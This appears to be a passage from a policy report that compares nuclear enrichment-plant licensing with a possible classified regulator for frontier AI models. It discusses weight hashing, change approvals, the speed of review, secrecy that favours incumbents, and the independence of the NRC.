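A developer could win approval for one model and release another. *Certified Safe* (2024) identifies this risk, along with the risks that a company will secretly use a model internally or release it without the required safeguards. The NRC deals with the same kind of substitution at enrichment plants by checking that the company has built the approved plant before allowing operation to begin.

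One simple AI equivalent would be for the agency to compute a cryptographic hash of the approved weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. Inspectors could later hash the weights on the developer's servers and compare the two hashes. They would still have to confirm that those servers were the ones handling customers' requests.

The hash covers only the weights, and a developer can make the same weights more dangerous by changing what surrounds them. The agency would therefore need something like the NRC's rule on plant changes. In this example, the developer might need approval before it:

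- trains the model further on nuclear physics or engineering;
- weakens or removes the filter for nuclear subjects;
- connects the model to new simulation software; or
- publishes the weights or lets customers retrain them.

The developer could make other changes without approval and report them. GLE would have had three months to report such changes at Wilmington, which is too long for a product that may change every week. The developer would also initially decide whether a change needed approval, and it might be wrong or have a commercial reason to say no.

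Inspection is of little use once a developer publishes the weights. Zhang and Henderson warn that nobody can take back a model released with nuclear secrets in its weights. The agency would have to assume that users would remove the safeguards, so it could base approval for publication only on tests of the model without them.

The enrichment cases offer little evidence of how well later inspections work, because the NRC does not publish a count of security breaches and withheld its readiness report on the Ohio plant. An AI agency could avoid that problem by publishing the number of inspections, failed checks and late reports from its first year.

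### Differences that could defeat the comparison

The most basic difference is who knows the secret. An enrichment company brings a secret design to the NRC, and its cleared engineers can defend it. In the example, NNSA holds the secret, so the developer has to trust a test it can't read and may not learn enough to fix a model that fails.

A few cleared employees could reduce the problem by reading the results at the government site and giving their colleagues instructions that reveal no secrets. NNSA did something similar with its warning signs for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. The agency could also follow the NRC's clearance procedure by explaining each refusal in as much detail as security allows. Getting employees cleared would be manageable for the few companies that build the most capable models, but harder for a small developer or one whose best engineers are foreign citizens.

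Another objection is that AI has no agreed safety limits. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that NIST's AI risk framework does not assign specific risk tolerances, and that full safety cases are not yet possible for models much more advanced than today's. But some of the NRC's limits began as words, such as "highly unlikely", and applicants and staff supplied the numbers. An AI agency could start the same way, with a limit such as the ten percentage points in the example.

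That reply works better for choosing a limit than for showing that a model meets it. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from the records of many valves, but nobody has comparable records of people trying to build weapons with AI. The NRC's approach to deliberate attack may be a better guide. For reactors and for plants that hold weapon-usable material, the NRC specifies how many attackers to assume and what skills and equipment they have, and the company must show that it can defeat them. An AI agency could specify the skills, time and money of the people a model must not help. It would have to keep raising those assumptions as people became better at using AI.

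Speed is a more serious difficulty. The fastest review of a commercial enrichment plant took 17 months, and a model might be outdated by then. Model size also quickly becomes a poor guide to ability. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters. In late 2023, a model with only 7 billion outperformed it. A license that applied only to very large models would soon miss some of the dangerous ones.

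The agency could do much of the review while the developer is still training the model, including approving the site, clearing the developer's representatives and agreeing on the design of the trial. It could then reuse the results for later models and examine only what had changed. The NRC does this with license amendments, although even the amendment for Centrus's 16 centrifuges took at least a year. The enrichment cases support the method, but they do not show that a regulator can finish such work in weeks.

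AI also lacks a fixed site. A developer can copy a model to another country much faster than it could move a centrifuge. Reddy argues for regulating AI companies rather than individual models, since nuclear rules apply to licensed operators rather than to each reactor component. That would let an agency keep authority over a developer as its models and data centers change. Hatz describes a related proposal to control the advanced chips that developers need, which are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. Neither approach would work well against someone who had stolen the weights or downloaded them legally.

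The objection that AI has too many uses is weaker against this procedure because the agency in the example judges only one claim about nuclear weapons, not every use of the model. For cyberattacks or biological weapons, it would need other tests and often help from others who hold the relevant secrets. Each added danger would make its work less like the review of a plant with one purpose.

### Who benefits from the secrecy

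Secret tests can protect a regulator that does poor work and a company whose model performs badly. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for government review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News. Without a published result, readers can't tell whether the model passed, or even whether the framework has a pass mark.

Secrecy also gives large companies an advantage, because a small company can hardly prepare for a test when only its competitors know the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed the framework with officials, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview.

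The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which the government secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the other. The policy group wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model.

The government has some reason to be cautious. Semafor's *View* argues that early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could have strategic value, which is a reason to keep it private. It also suggests that the government may have little to hide, because the science of testing is still immature. That weakens the case for keeping the criteria secret, since outside experts could help improve them.

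Outsiders have had little success in forcing disclosure. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the US government's AI evaluation framework (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government then released 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

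Some safeguards would not require releasing any secrets. The agency could publish the outcome of every review, including failures, with a list of the withheld passages and the legal reason for withholding each one. It could also bar the officials who recommend approval from deciding what to classify. Judges could check that an authorized official had used the right classification guide, though NRC Licensing Boards may not have that power.

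These safeguards depend on a regulator that can resist pressure, and the NRC's ability to do so is less secure than it used to be. Congress separated the NRC from the agency that promoted nuclear power because having one agency both promote and regulate it was a conflict of interest, as Just Security explains. Executive orders in 2025 gave the White House budget office oversight of the NRC's rulemaking and required faster licensing, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence*.

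Sunstein thinks recent Supreme Court decisions make it unlikely that Congress could create an independent AI commission. A president could publicly promise not to remove an AI commission's members without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. A commissioner who objected to a favored company's classified test results could therefore be fired, and might not be allowed to tell the public what the objection was.
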